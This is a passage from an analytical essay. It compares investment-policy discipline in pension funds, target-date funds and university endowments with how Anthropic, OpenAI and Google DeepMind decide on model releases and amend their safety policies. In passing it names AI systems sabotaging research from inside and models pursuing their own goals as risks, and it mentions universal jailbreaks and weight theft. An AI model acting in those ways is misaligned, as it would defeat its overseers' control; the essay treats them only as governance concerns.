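Neither Kjaer nor Ang was a neutral judge, since Kjaer had helped build the Norwegian system and Ang had advised the finance ministry. A comparison of Norway with CalPERS also can't separate the effect of good governance from the effect of oil revenue. But the argument requires that the owner can't quietly abandon the rule, not that the owner is calmer than the manager. Norway's ministry would have had to abandon its rule in front of parliament.

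### Buying without a decision

Target-date funds go further. A saver or their employer picks the fund for the year in which the saver expects to retire. The fund holds a suitable mix of shares and bonds, moves gradually towards bonds as the date approaches, and keeps trading back to its current target. If a saver has $100,000 in a fund with 80 percent in shares, and those shares fall by 30 percent, the fund buys $4,800 of shares, probably without the saver knowing.

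Assets in target-date funds grew from about $8 billion in 2000 to more than $2 trillion in 2019, helped by a 2006 law that encouraged US employers to enrol staff in them by default. In *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* (2023), Jonathan Parker, Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun found that these funds sell shares after the stock market has done well and buy after it has done badly. Many small investors do the opposite, so the funds have turned a large group of savers into contrarians. The trades are big enough to affect prices, and shares that the funds held more heavily had lower returns after strong markets.

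The study shows that automatic rules get carried out on a large scale, not that they make savers richer. Savers can still sell the whole fund on any day, but they are never asked to approve an alarming trade, and stopping the purchases takes more effort than letting them continue. The Jensens, by contrast, are asked to approve such trades, and going ahead with a purchase takes them more effort than stopping it.

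Automation also leaves discretion with the fund company, which chooses the asset mix and can change it. Automation works here because the company can calculate each trade from market prices and reverse it the next day at little cost.

### Who decides at Anthropic

For ordinary decisions, Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the Jensens' than to Norway's. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will train or release. They share the decision with the board and the LTBT afterwards.

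Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member whose duties include approving relevant decisions about models, checking major contracts against the policy and making sure safety work has enough resources. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. A second signature is valuable only if the second person would sometimes withhold it. Suppose the officer and the chief executive would each let through 30 percent of dangerous models and block 10 percent of safe ones. If they judge independently and both must agree to a release, they let through 9 percent of the dangerous models and block 19 percent of the safe ones. If the officer always defers to the chief executive, the figures stay at 30 and 10 percent.

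Both may also have a large financial stake. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so each co-founder owns about 1.4 percent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, which would make each stake worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce that by about $400 million. Norway's fund managers have nothing comparable at risk when they buy shares.

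The chief executive and the officer need the agreement of others in one situation. The board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk argument plays a "major role" in Anthropic's decision to proceed. This is the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. Either body can therefore block a decision that relies heavily on the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. But the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so the person whose decision might be blocked presumably also decides whether the board and the trust get to vote.

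Anthropic's prospectus describes another check before each release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the company's Frontier Red Team examines abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that its findings may lead the company to delay, restrict or withhold a model. The red team supplies evidence and management acts on it. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this process. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

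Sharma wants companies to specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can authorise an override. Anyone who overrides a pause should record their reasons before the release. Anthropic's policy does fairly well at setting out who decides. It is weaker on timing, because the board and the trust hear of most decisions only after the executives have made them.

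### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The LTBT is the part of Anthropic that most resembles Norway's finance ministry. Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. They hold a Class T share, which lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. In late October the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

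*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees of Anthropic's trust authority over daily management and strategy. Apart from the veto on certain Risk Reports, they have to work through the directors. To stop a release that management favours, they would have to persuade the board to forbid it, or replace directors until the board did. The board could then instruct the chief executive, or dismiss a chief executive who refused. A few days before Anthropic published the prospectus, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, had described a more powerful trust that could block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

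That process takes time, so early warning matters. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that before the share sale, the company's charter required it to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The writer presumed the notice was meant to let the trust intervene through its directors. The policy's rule for ordinary Risk Reports requires no such notice.

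The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the two groups had split over a release, he would have had the deciding vote on his own decision. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

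The trust's powers also have outside limits. Just before the share sale, Anthropic planned to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. It gives the founders no direct control over the trust's four seats, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Non-founder employees vote on certain limited matters through another special class of shares.

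Requiring the employees' agreement protects the trust from the founders acting alone. It protects less against commercial pressure, because employees with shares also gain when the company does well. Ordinary shareholders can do little to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, outside investors who want to enforce it must hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. If that group made up half the value of a $1.5 trillion company, they would need $75 billion of stock. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, so in practice the trustees would probably have to defend their own powers.

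The balance will change as the founders leave. Their special share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Until then, if a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

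The trustees' backgrounds support that description, though it isn't obviously a fault. Officials at Norway's finance ministry don't need to be good stock pickers, because their rule sets how many shares the fund should hold. Anthropic's thresholds give the trustees no such number, so they have to judge an argument about risk that the company's specialists have prepared. To do that, they need either their own specialists or outside reviewers they trust.

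They would also have to be willing to use powers that could break up the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. As Stokel-Walker recounts, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over safety, so a fight over a dangerous model might end differently. But the episode shows that staff who can leave together may have more power than a board with the legal right to decide. Norway's fund managers could resign too, but the ministry could hire others to buy the same shares.

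### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has since given a safety committee an explicit right to stop releases. Under its Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees both. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general confirmed that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

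The committee can act on a single model without replacing anybody, which on paper makes its power stronger than the LTBT's. It can also be stricter than the written rule. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company as well.

The committee is less detached from the company's profits, because the foundation owns 26 percent of the business and many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. A foundation can also spend its profits on charity, so its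 directors may want a release for charitable as well as selfish reasons.

Google DeepMind keeps the decision within the company. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal bodies that might approve the response when a model nears a threshold: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Under the September 2025 version, the appropriate governance body must find the safety case adequate before a model's public launch, but its members work for the company that will sell the model. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

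| Person or body | Power over a release | Interest in going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Founders own about 1.4 percent each |
| Anthropic's board | Can instruct or replace management; must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Includes two founders |
| LTBT | Must approve the same reports; otherwise acts through directors | None intended |
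| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends only | Works for the company |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | Answers for the company's results |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Foundation owns 26 percent |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve or reject the safety case | Work for the company |

None of these companies fully reproduces the Norwegian arrangement, in which an owner with no stake in breaking the rule states the required action and a manager carries it out. The LTBT is independent but has no routine say over releases, while OpenAI's committee, which does have one, is less independent.

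### What a lab could make automatic

A lab could automate its responses, as target-date funds do, only where a computer can detect the trigger and the company can easily undo the response. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a good candidate. Access controls could stop researchers from loading a new model for capabilities work until the fifteenth day, so nobody would have to refuse an impatient colleague. A person would still have to record when training ended.

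Approvals could work the same way. The release software could block a model's launch until it had the completed test results and every required signature. At present, an executive who wants to skip a step may only have to let the launch go ahead. Under this design, they would have to request an override, and the software would record who asked and why. A company could also have its models stop answering certain kinds of requests whenever the classifiers that screen those requests fail. An engineer with enough access could defeat any of these controls, so the company should require two people to change them, including one outside the team launching the model.

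Automatic responses to uncertain estimates should be short. In the earlier example, an action line at 1.5 set off a false alarm in 23 percent of checks when AI was progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. With four checks a year, the company would average about 0.9 false alarms a year. It would lose about 13 days a year if each one led to a 14-day hold, but more than five months if each led to a six-month halt. With losses that large, its managers would soon find a reason to switch the rule off.

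US stock exchanges use short automatic pauses for a similar reason. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 percent. Only a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day. The pause gives people time to find out whether the panic is justified, so the exchanges don't need to know beforehand. A lab could likewise have an alarming test result automatically stop a launch for two weeks and let people decide what to do next.

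That decision can't be automatic. It takes judgement to decide whether mixed evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards are strong enough and whether its benefits justify the remaining risk, so a lab can only choose whose judgement to rely on. Anthropic could move closer to Norway's arrangement by requiring the LTBT to approve every Risk Report that covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold, whatever argument the company uses. Staff would still do the analysis, and the chief executive could still be more cautious than the trustees.

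The change would slow some decisions, and the trustees would need a technical staff. It could also replace one bias with another. Executives gain from a release, so they may underweight its harms, whereas trustees would share the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product, so they may underweight the benefits. Norway's ministry has less of this problem because it can lose by holding too few shares as well as too many, and the benchmark's returns reveal both mistakes. Recording forecasts before each decision would also help, if they covered the benefits lost to a delay as well as the harms prevented.

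## Setting how the rule may be changed

An executive who finds a safety policy inconvenient can override it by making an exception without changing the text, or amend the text to permit what they want to do. An executive who controls both processes will use whichever is easier.

In the earlier release example, the person deciding counted only 60 of a harm of 100, and a charge of 40 for overriding the ban led them to the right choice every time. Suppose they could instead rewrite the ban at a personal loss of 10. They would never incur the charge of 40, even though it would still be in the text, and they would release any model with a benefit above 70, which is a mistake when the benefit is below 100. The average loss from wrong releases would be 3 per decision, compared with zero under the charge of 40 and 5.3 with no rule.

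### When an investor may revise the statement

CFA Institute's professional standards advise members to update a client's investment policy at least once a year, and before making any material change to the client's investments. Between scheduled reviews, the usual reason to revise the policy is a change in the client's life or finances, such as retirement, illness, an inheritance or a new tax liability. A fall in share prices is not a reason to revise it, because the client chose the target mix knowing that prices could fall.

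But a crash can also change a client's circumstances. Suppose a 55-year-old holds 60 percent in shares and expects to work for another ten years. A 30 percent fall in shares costs them 18 percent of the portfolio, but they don't need the money yet, so the policy still suits them. If they also lose their job in the crash and must live on their savings, a more cautious mix may be right. An adviser can separate the two cases by asking whether the revision would still make sense if prices had not moved. It would for a client who has lost their job, but not for one who only fears a further fall.

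The convention also allows changes based on evidence about markets. If bond yields fall for a decade, a pension fund can reasonably conclude that its old mix of assets will no longer pay the promised pensions. It should reach that conclusion at a scheduled review, using the same analysis as in an ordinary year.

An AI company can adapt the adviser's question by asking whether it would still want an amendment if no rival were about to release a model and no deadline were near. An amendment prompted by new findings about how an attack works would pass this test, but one prompted by a safeguard running behind schedule would not.

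### Universities that paid less than their own rules

US universities typically set each year's spending from their endowments at around 5 percent of the endowment's average value over the past few years. The averaging protects the university's budget from sudden swings. Suppose an endowment is worth 100 at the end of three successive years and then falls to 70. The average over the latest three years is 90, so at a 5 percent rate the payout falls from 5 to 4.5, a 10 percent cut after a 30 percent loss.

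In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014), Jeffrey Brown, Stephen Dimmock, Jun-Koo Kang and Scott Weisbenner tested whether universities keep to such rules by comparing their actual payouts with what their stated policies implied. After losses, universities cut payouts below the level in their own rules, but they made no matching increase after gains. The losses also led to cuts in university staff.

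Universities have a reasonable defence. Trustees are supposed to preserve the endowment for future students, and spending 4.5 from an endowment that has fallen to 70 uses up 6.4 percent of it. For much of the period, state laws also restricted spending from any gift whose value had fallen below the original donation. Trustees often regard a payout rule as guidance they may depart from.

But the cuts were larger where the endowment's value was close to what it had been when the university's president took office. That comparison might affect the president's reputation, but it has no bearing on a student's need for a scholarship. The paper calls the behaviour "endowment hoarding". The trustees departed from their spending rule during bad markets, when the rule was meant to keep spending steady.

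The universities in this study mostly overrode their rules, but endowments also amend theirs. Keith Brown and Cristian Tiu studied endowment spending policies in the years around the 2008 crisis and found that universities changed their formulas surprisingly often. A trustee who wants to spend less can ignore the formula or choose a new one, and neither requires the consent of the students and staff who lose out.

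### The hedge that CalPERS ended

CalPERS made a different kind of change shortly before the crash of 2020. It had hired two firms, Universa Investments and LongTail Alpha, to buy options that would pay out heavily if markets collapsed. Ben Meng, who became chief investment officer in January 2019, decided later that year to end the programme. The fund withdrew from the Universa hedge weeks before shares plunged. Bloomberg reported in April 2020 that CalPERS had missed a gain of more than $1 billion.

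Meng argued that the options cost too much and that CalPERS could not buy enough of them to protect a fund of about $400 billion. CalPERS had cheaper protection in government bonds and less volatile shares. The argument is serious, since $1 billion was only 0.25 percent of the fund. CalPERS also made the change in a calm market, as the convention recommends, so the bad timing alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

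The case is more useful for showing how misleading a short record can be. Suppose a hedge costs 1 a year and pays 12 in a crash, and the chance of a crash in any year is one in ten. The hedge pays 1.2 a year on average, so it is worth buying. But there is a 73 percent chance that the first three years will pass without a crash, and a committee reviewing the hedge would then see three straight losses. The committee would learn almost nothing from those losses, because it expected them when it bought the hedge.

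A safeguard against a rare catastrophe will look just as wasteful in most years. A company that wants to drop one should therefore identify something it has learned since adopting it, beyond the fact that the safeguard has cost a lot and nothing has happened. Meng's analysis would qualify if it showed that the hedge could never grow large enough to matter.

### Nine versions in under three years

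Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The following classification is based on the log of changes at the end of the policy. "Looser" means that the company has to do less or has more freedom to decide what to do, not that the change was wrong.

| Version | Date | Direction | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Starting point | First thresholds and required safeguards |
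| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Mixed, mostly looser | Less frequent testing, no fixed buffer and less detailed safeguard requirements; but a new threshold for AI research, and outside expert input |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Mixed | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Looser | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
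| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Mixed, mostly looser | No implied commitment to pause; but Risk Reports, a Roadmap and some outside review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Neutral | Clearer wording, including on the company's freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Stricter | LTBT can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Unclear | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons; the log gives the purpose but not the direction |
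| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Mostly looser | Narrower research threshold, and fewer staff see the full Risk Report; but the company must disclose redactions |

Version 3.2 is the only amendment that tightened the policy without loosening anything. Counting amendments this way can be misleading, because a company that starts with an ambitious policy has more to loosen than one that starts with a weak policy. The content of the changes is more informative. Most of the surviving additions concern what Anthropic must disclose and who reviews it, while most of the removals concern what it must build, test or refrain from doing.

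Anthropic also began revising its policy more often. The second version came 13 months after the first, but Anthropic published five versions in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026. An investor who reviewed a policy once a year would have reviewed it two or three times in the whole period. Version 3.4 was still in force when Zinner wrote about it in mid-November.

Anthropic gave a reason for nearly every change, and some of the reasons are persuasive. In version 3.4 it stopped sharing unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, and promised instead to share them with at least 200 people. Leaks become more likely as a company grows, and staff with ordinary clearance still get a version with few redactions. But the change reduces the number of employees who could notice if the public version left out something important.

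Other changes followed lapses. When Anthropic published version 2.0, it disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and it dropped the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders would probably not have found out. But a missed deadline can mean that the deadline was unreasonable or that the company didn't try hard enough, and a company that amends the rule after each lapse will always blame the rule rather than its own effort.

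### Excluding insiders from the security standard

Anthropic amended a footnote in its safety policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. This is the clearest case of a lab loosening a requirement just before it took effect.

Anthropic explained in its log that the dangers in question didn't require protection against sophisticated insiders. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's restrictions on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Only a few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the company worried mainly about AI systems carrying out sabotage from inside, which requires no theft.

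This explanation compares two routes to the same harm, but a company has to guard against the less likely route too, if it is likely enough. Engineers can fix a jailbreak once they find it, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief has posted them online. A single such theft would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic could answer that very few employees would want to do this, and it may well be right, but its explanation concerns how many were able to.

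Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites lack of time, which is not the reason Anthropic gives. Both reasons may be true, but they justify different actions. Anthropic was right to remove the protection from the standard if it was unnecessary, but if it was necessary and impossible to finish in time, Anthropic should have postponed the release or admitted that it had not met the standard.

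The timing would trouble anyone used to the convention for investment policies. In October 2024, Anthropic had already clarified which attackers the standard covered, and when it explained the change in May, it mentioned no discovery since then. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that the company had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic did publish the change and a comparison of the two texts on its website, where it called the revision minor.

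Six weeks earlier, a less noticeable change in version 2.1 had ended Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the change also meant that Anthropic could activate ASL-3 without having defined the tests for ASL-4.

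### The end of the implied pause

Most readers took the "public commitment" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

The commitment always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in a footnote, broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

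Version 3.0 removed the promise, turned protection against theft by state-backed attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers. In return, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and it kept the protections already in place.

Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It had considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because outsiders would have found the change much harder to detect if it had kept the promise in name and quietly made it easy to meet.

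Anthropic also said it was making the change before it reached the higher levels, which is when an investor would want to revise a policy. But it was already close to one threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model didn't cross the first automated research threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective. Crossing it would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and that requirement.

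The suspicion this raises is only partly fair, because Anthropic was largely meeting the duty it gave up. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable models without waiting for a finding that they had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 that same day, and the new Risk Reports continued the practice.

### The case for judging each revision on its merits

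Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy for about a year, thinks the old one had design faults and doesn't regard the change as a regrettable necessity. He thinks people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he objects to readers who see any loosening as dishonourable. He wants it to be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons", but he doesn't want every change to be hard.

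He argues that a rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder if its drafters foresaw the situation correctly, but can get in the way of the right one if they were mistaken. AI changes quickly, so mistakes are likely, and he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed.

He also describes drawbacks that people drafting strict rules tend to overlook. The employees who care most about safety often do the work that the policy requires, so a badly chosen requirement keeps them from better projects. Colleagues who find the requirements unreasonable may turn against safety work in general. The pressure he felt over capability thresholds is another drawback.

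Perhaps most importantly, Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious original policy if he had known that people would treat it as sacred. He had seen it as a version to improve on. If critics punish every loosening, companies will promise less at the start, and the public may end up with rules that are never loosened because they require so little.

Karnofsky considered two ways to postpone the change. Anthropic could have kept the old policy until the last moment, but he thought that abandoning a promise just as it became inconvenient would encourage other companies to do the same. It could also have written the new policy and held it in reserve until it needed the exception. He didn't think this was obviously wrong, but he feared that two incompatible plans would confuse employees.

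He expects the new policy to rely heavily on embarrassment for enforcement. If a team misses a public goal, managers will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect it. He accepts that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training, and that nobody yet knows whether it will be strong enough.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics of the change object that people had relied on the promise. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, and they agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They also note that some people think the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

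Anthropic's strategy depends on people relying on its commitments. Amodei writes that many employees joined because the company was known for a responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which practice attracted them. Those companies then become more interested in adopting it. A recruit who turned down another job because of the pause commitment cannot easily reverse that choice if Anthropic later amends the commitment.

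Anthropic does not seem to have broken the terms of its policy. It had always reserved the right to revise the text, and the exception allowed it to lower its safeguards in some circumstances. But few readers would give a footnote as much weight as a commitment on the first page. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the wrong impression and that Anthropic was responsible. So "misleading" seems a fairer description than "broken promise", though a recruit or regulator who relied on the commitment might not care much about the difference.

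Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, have mixed views of the change. They disliked it at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny under the old policy, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting the same danger would. They became more positive after studying the change more closely, because they had never thought a pause likely and they prefer honesty about limits to a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

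In their analysis, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the exception, or drop the commitment openly. They prefer the last option. But they think the company could have kept more obligations that don't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of ability. Both would have been relatively small burdens. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will loosen theirs too, without adopting the new reports.

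Events since then support parts of both positions. The Risk Reports have produced information that the old policy might not have. METR published a critical review of part of the August report, although Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold that would make such a review compulsory. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a halt to releases that came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic can evidently hold back releases without that commitment, but it can also resume them whenever it likes.

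Karnofsky's standard has a practical weakness because outsiders often can't judge an amendment on its merits. The company has the test results and redacts some of them, and the people who know most about the merits are under pressure. Whether an amendment loosens or tightens the policy is therefore evidence of whether it is a mistake. Suppose a company has ten good opportunities to loosen its policy and ten bad but convenient ones. If it takes all of the good ones and six of the bad ones, 6 of its 16 loosenings, or 38 percent, will be mistakes. Unnecessary tightenings should be rarer because they burden the company.

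This supports a mild presumption against loosening, though most of the company's amendments would still be good. If a company could overcome the presumption by following a known procedure, that would also answer Karnofsky's worry about timid first drafts, because people drafting an ambitious policy would know in advance how to correct its mistakes without disgrace.

### Procedures for making a change

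Some investors have to follow such a procedure. Under a US law of 1940, a mutual fund needs its shareholders' approval to change any policy it has designated as fundamental. Under a separate rule, a fund whose name suggests a focus, such as bonds, must normally keep at least 80 percent of its assets in that kind of investment. The fund must either make this policy fundamental or give shareholders 60 days' notice before changing it. The notice gives investors who dislike the new policy time to sell before it takes effect.

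Norway took longer to decide to raise its wealth fund's target for shares from just over 60 percent to 70. In October 2016, most members of a government commission recommended 70 percent, but its chairman, the economist Knut Anton Mork, publicly dissented in favor of 50. The central bank then advised 75. The government settled on 70 in February 2017 and put the proposal to parliament that spring. The change let the fund take more risk, and Norwegians had months to read the arguments on both sides before it happened.

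Anthropic's procedure is much faster. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and log the differences. In earlier versions, it promised to publish changes before they took effect, so the minimum notice is now slightly shorter.

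| Change | Notice | Approval | Published reasons | Wait before a loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund's fundamental policy | Before the vote | Shareholders | Yes, in the material for the vote | Until the vote |
| Mutual fund's 80 percent policy, if not fundamental | 60 days | Fund's board | Notice describes the change | 60 days |
| Norway's target for shares | Months | Ministry, after debate in parliament | Yes | Until parliament has debated it |
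| Anthropic's policy | None required | Board, in consultation with the LTBT | Usual, but not required | None |

Consultation lets the trust object to an amendment but not block it. The trust's only sanction is to replace directors, and the amendment would be in force before it had done so. The trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers and certain Risk Reports, but Anthropic could remove both powers through an amendment that doesn't need the trust's approval.

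OpenAI's procedure is similar. Under its Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group considers proposed changes and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year. However, it doesn't have to wait before a looser rule takes effect.

California's frontier AI law requires a large developer that materially changes the safety framework it publishes under the law to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification can come after the change. This duty may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

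Anthropic explains changes to its policy better than its rules require. It explained version 3.0 at length, lets readers compare most versions with their predecessors, and included a section on recent amendments in its *Risk Report* (2026). When it completes or substantially modifies a goal in the Roadmap, it moves the old wording to a public archive, so readers can see what it originally promised. Anthropic keeps these goals outside the policy, much as an investor puts details that change often in an appendix, so it has less reason to amend the main text.

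### What a waiting period would have changed

Delay is the largest difference between Anthropic's procedure and the financial ones. A company could let stricter rules take effect immediately but make looser ones wait, say, 90 days after publication. Applied to four of Anthropic's past changes, such a rule would have had these effects:

| Loosening | Took effect | With a 90-day wait | Likely difference |
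|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | 31 March 2025 | 29 June 2025 | The duty would have applied when ASL-3 began on 22 May |
| Sophisticated insiders excluded from the security standard | 14 May 2025 | 12 August 2025 | Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard, delay Claude Opus 4 or admit an exception |
| No implied commitment to pause | 24 February 2026 | 25 May 2026 | Probably little |
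| Narrower automated research threshold | 8 July 2026 | 6 October 2026 | The August Risk Report would have used the earlier definition |

The wait would have mattered most for the smallest amendments. Dropping the pause commitment was the most controversial change, but Anthropic made it months before declaring that it had met a high threshold. Waiting until May would therefore probably not have changed any release, though it would have prolonged the daily distortions that Karnofsky describes. The footnote about insiders attracted much less attention, but delaying it would have forced the company to make an awkward choice in public.

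The right length for the waiting period depends on how long the pressure lasts. Suppose that episodes of pressure, such as a race to match a rival's launch, last two months on average and have the same chance of ending on any day. About 61 percent would outlast a 30-day wait, 22 percent a 90-day wait and 5 percent a 180-day wait. A longer wait therefore stops more bad amendments, but it also keeps a mistaken rule in force for longer. If the company needs to act sooner, it can override the rule in that particular case and give its reasons, leaving the rule in place for the next decision.

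Managers could get around the wait by publishing loosenings long before they needed them. A drafter could reduce this risk by making an amendment lapse unless the board confirms it when the wait ends. Someone also has to decide whether a change is a loosening. Version 3.0 ended the pause commitment and also added new reports that nearly everyone welcomed, and a company could call such a package stricter overall. If the board voted on each change separately, the reports could begin at once while the loosening went through the wait.

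Karnofsky would probably resist separating the two changes. He thinks the new reports are at least partly incompatible with the old commitments, because a company will find it harder to be candid about high risk if admitting it means having to pause. That is a good reason to make both changes eventually, but it doesn't show that 90 days of overlap would have done much damage.

Anthropic may soon amend the policy again. In its prospectus amendment of 2 November, the company warned that it might rewrite the policy as it approached the automated research threshold, according to Ghosts in the Machine's daily news briefing *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has since declared that threshold met and postponed its next large training run until January. Under the present rules, it could publish a looser policy on the day the training begins.

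## Checking compliance and attaching consequences

A company can break its safety policy without amending it or recording an override. Whether the policy still restrains the company then depends on who would notice and what they could do about it.

### Who can enforce an investment policy statement

A private investor's IPS binds the people the investor hires, but not the investor. The Jensens can claim compensation if their adviser buys something the statement forbids. But if they order a panicked sale themselves, the adviser can only argue with them or resign.

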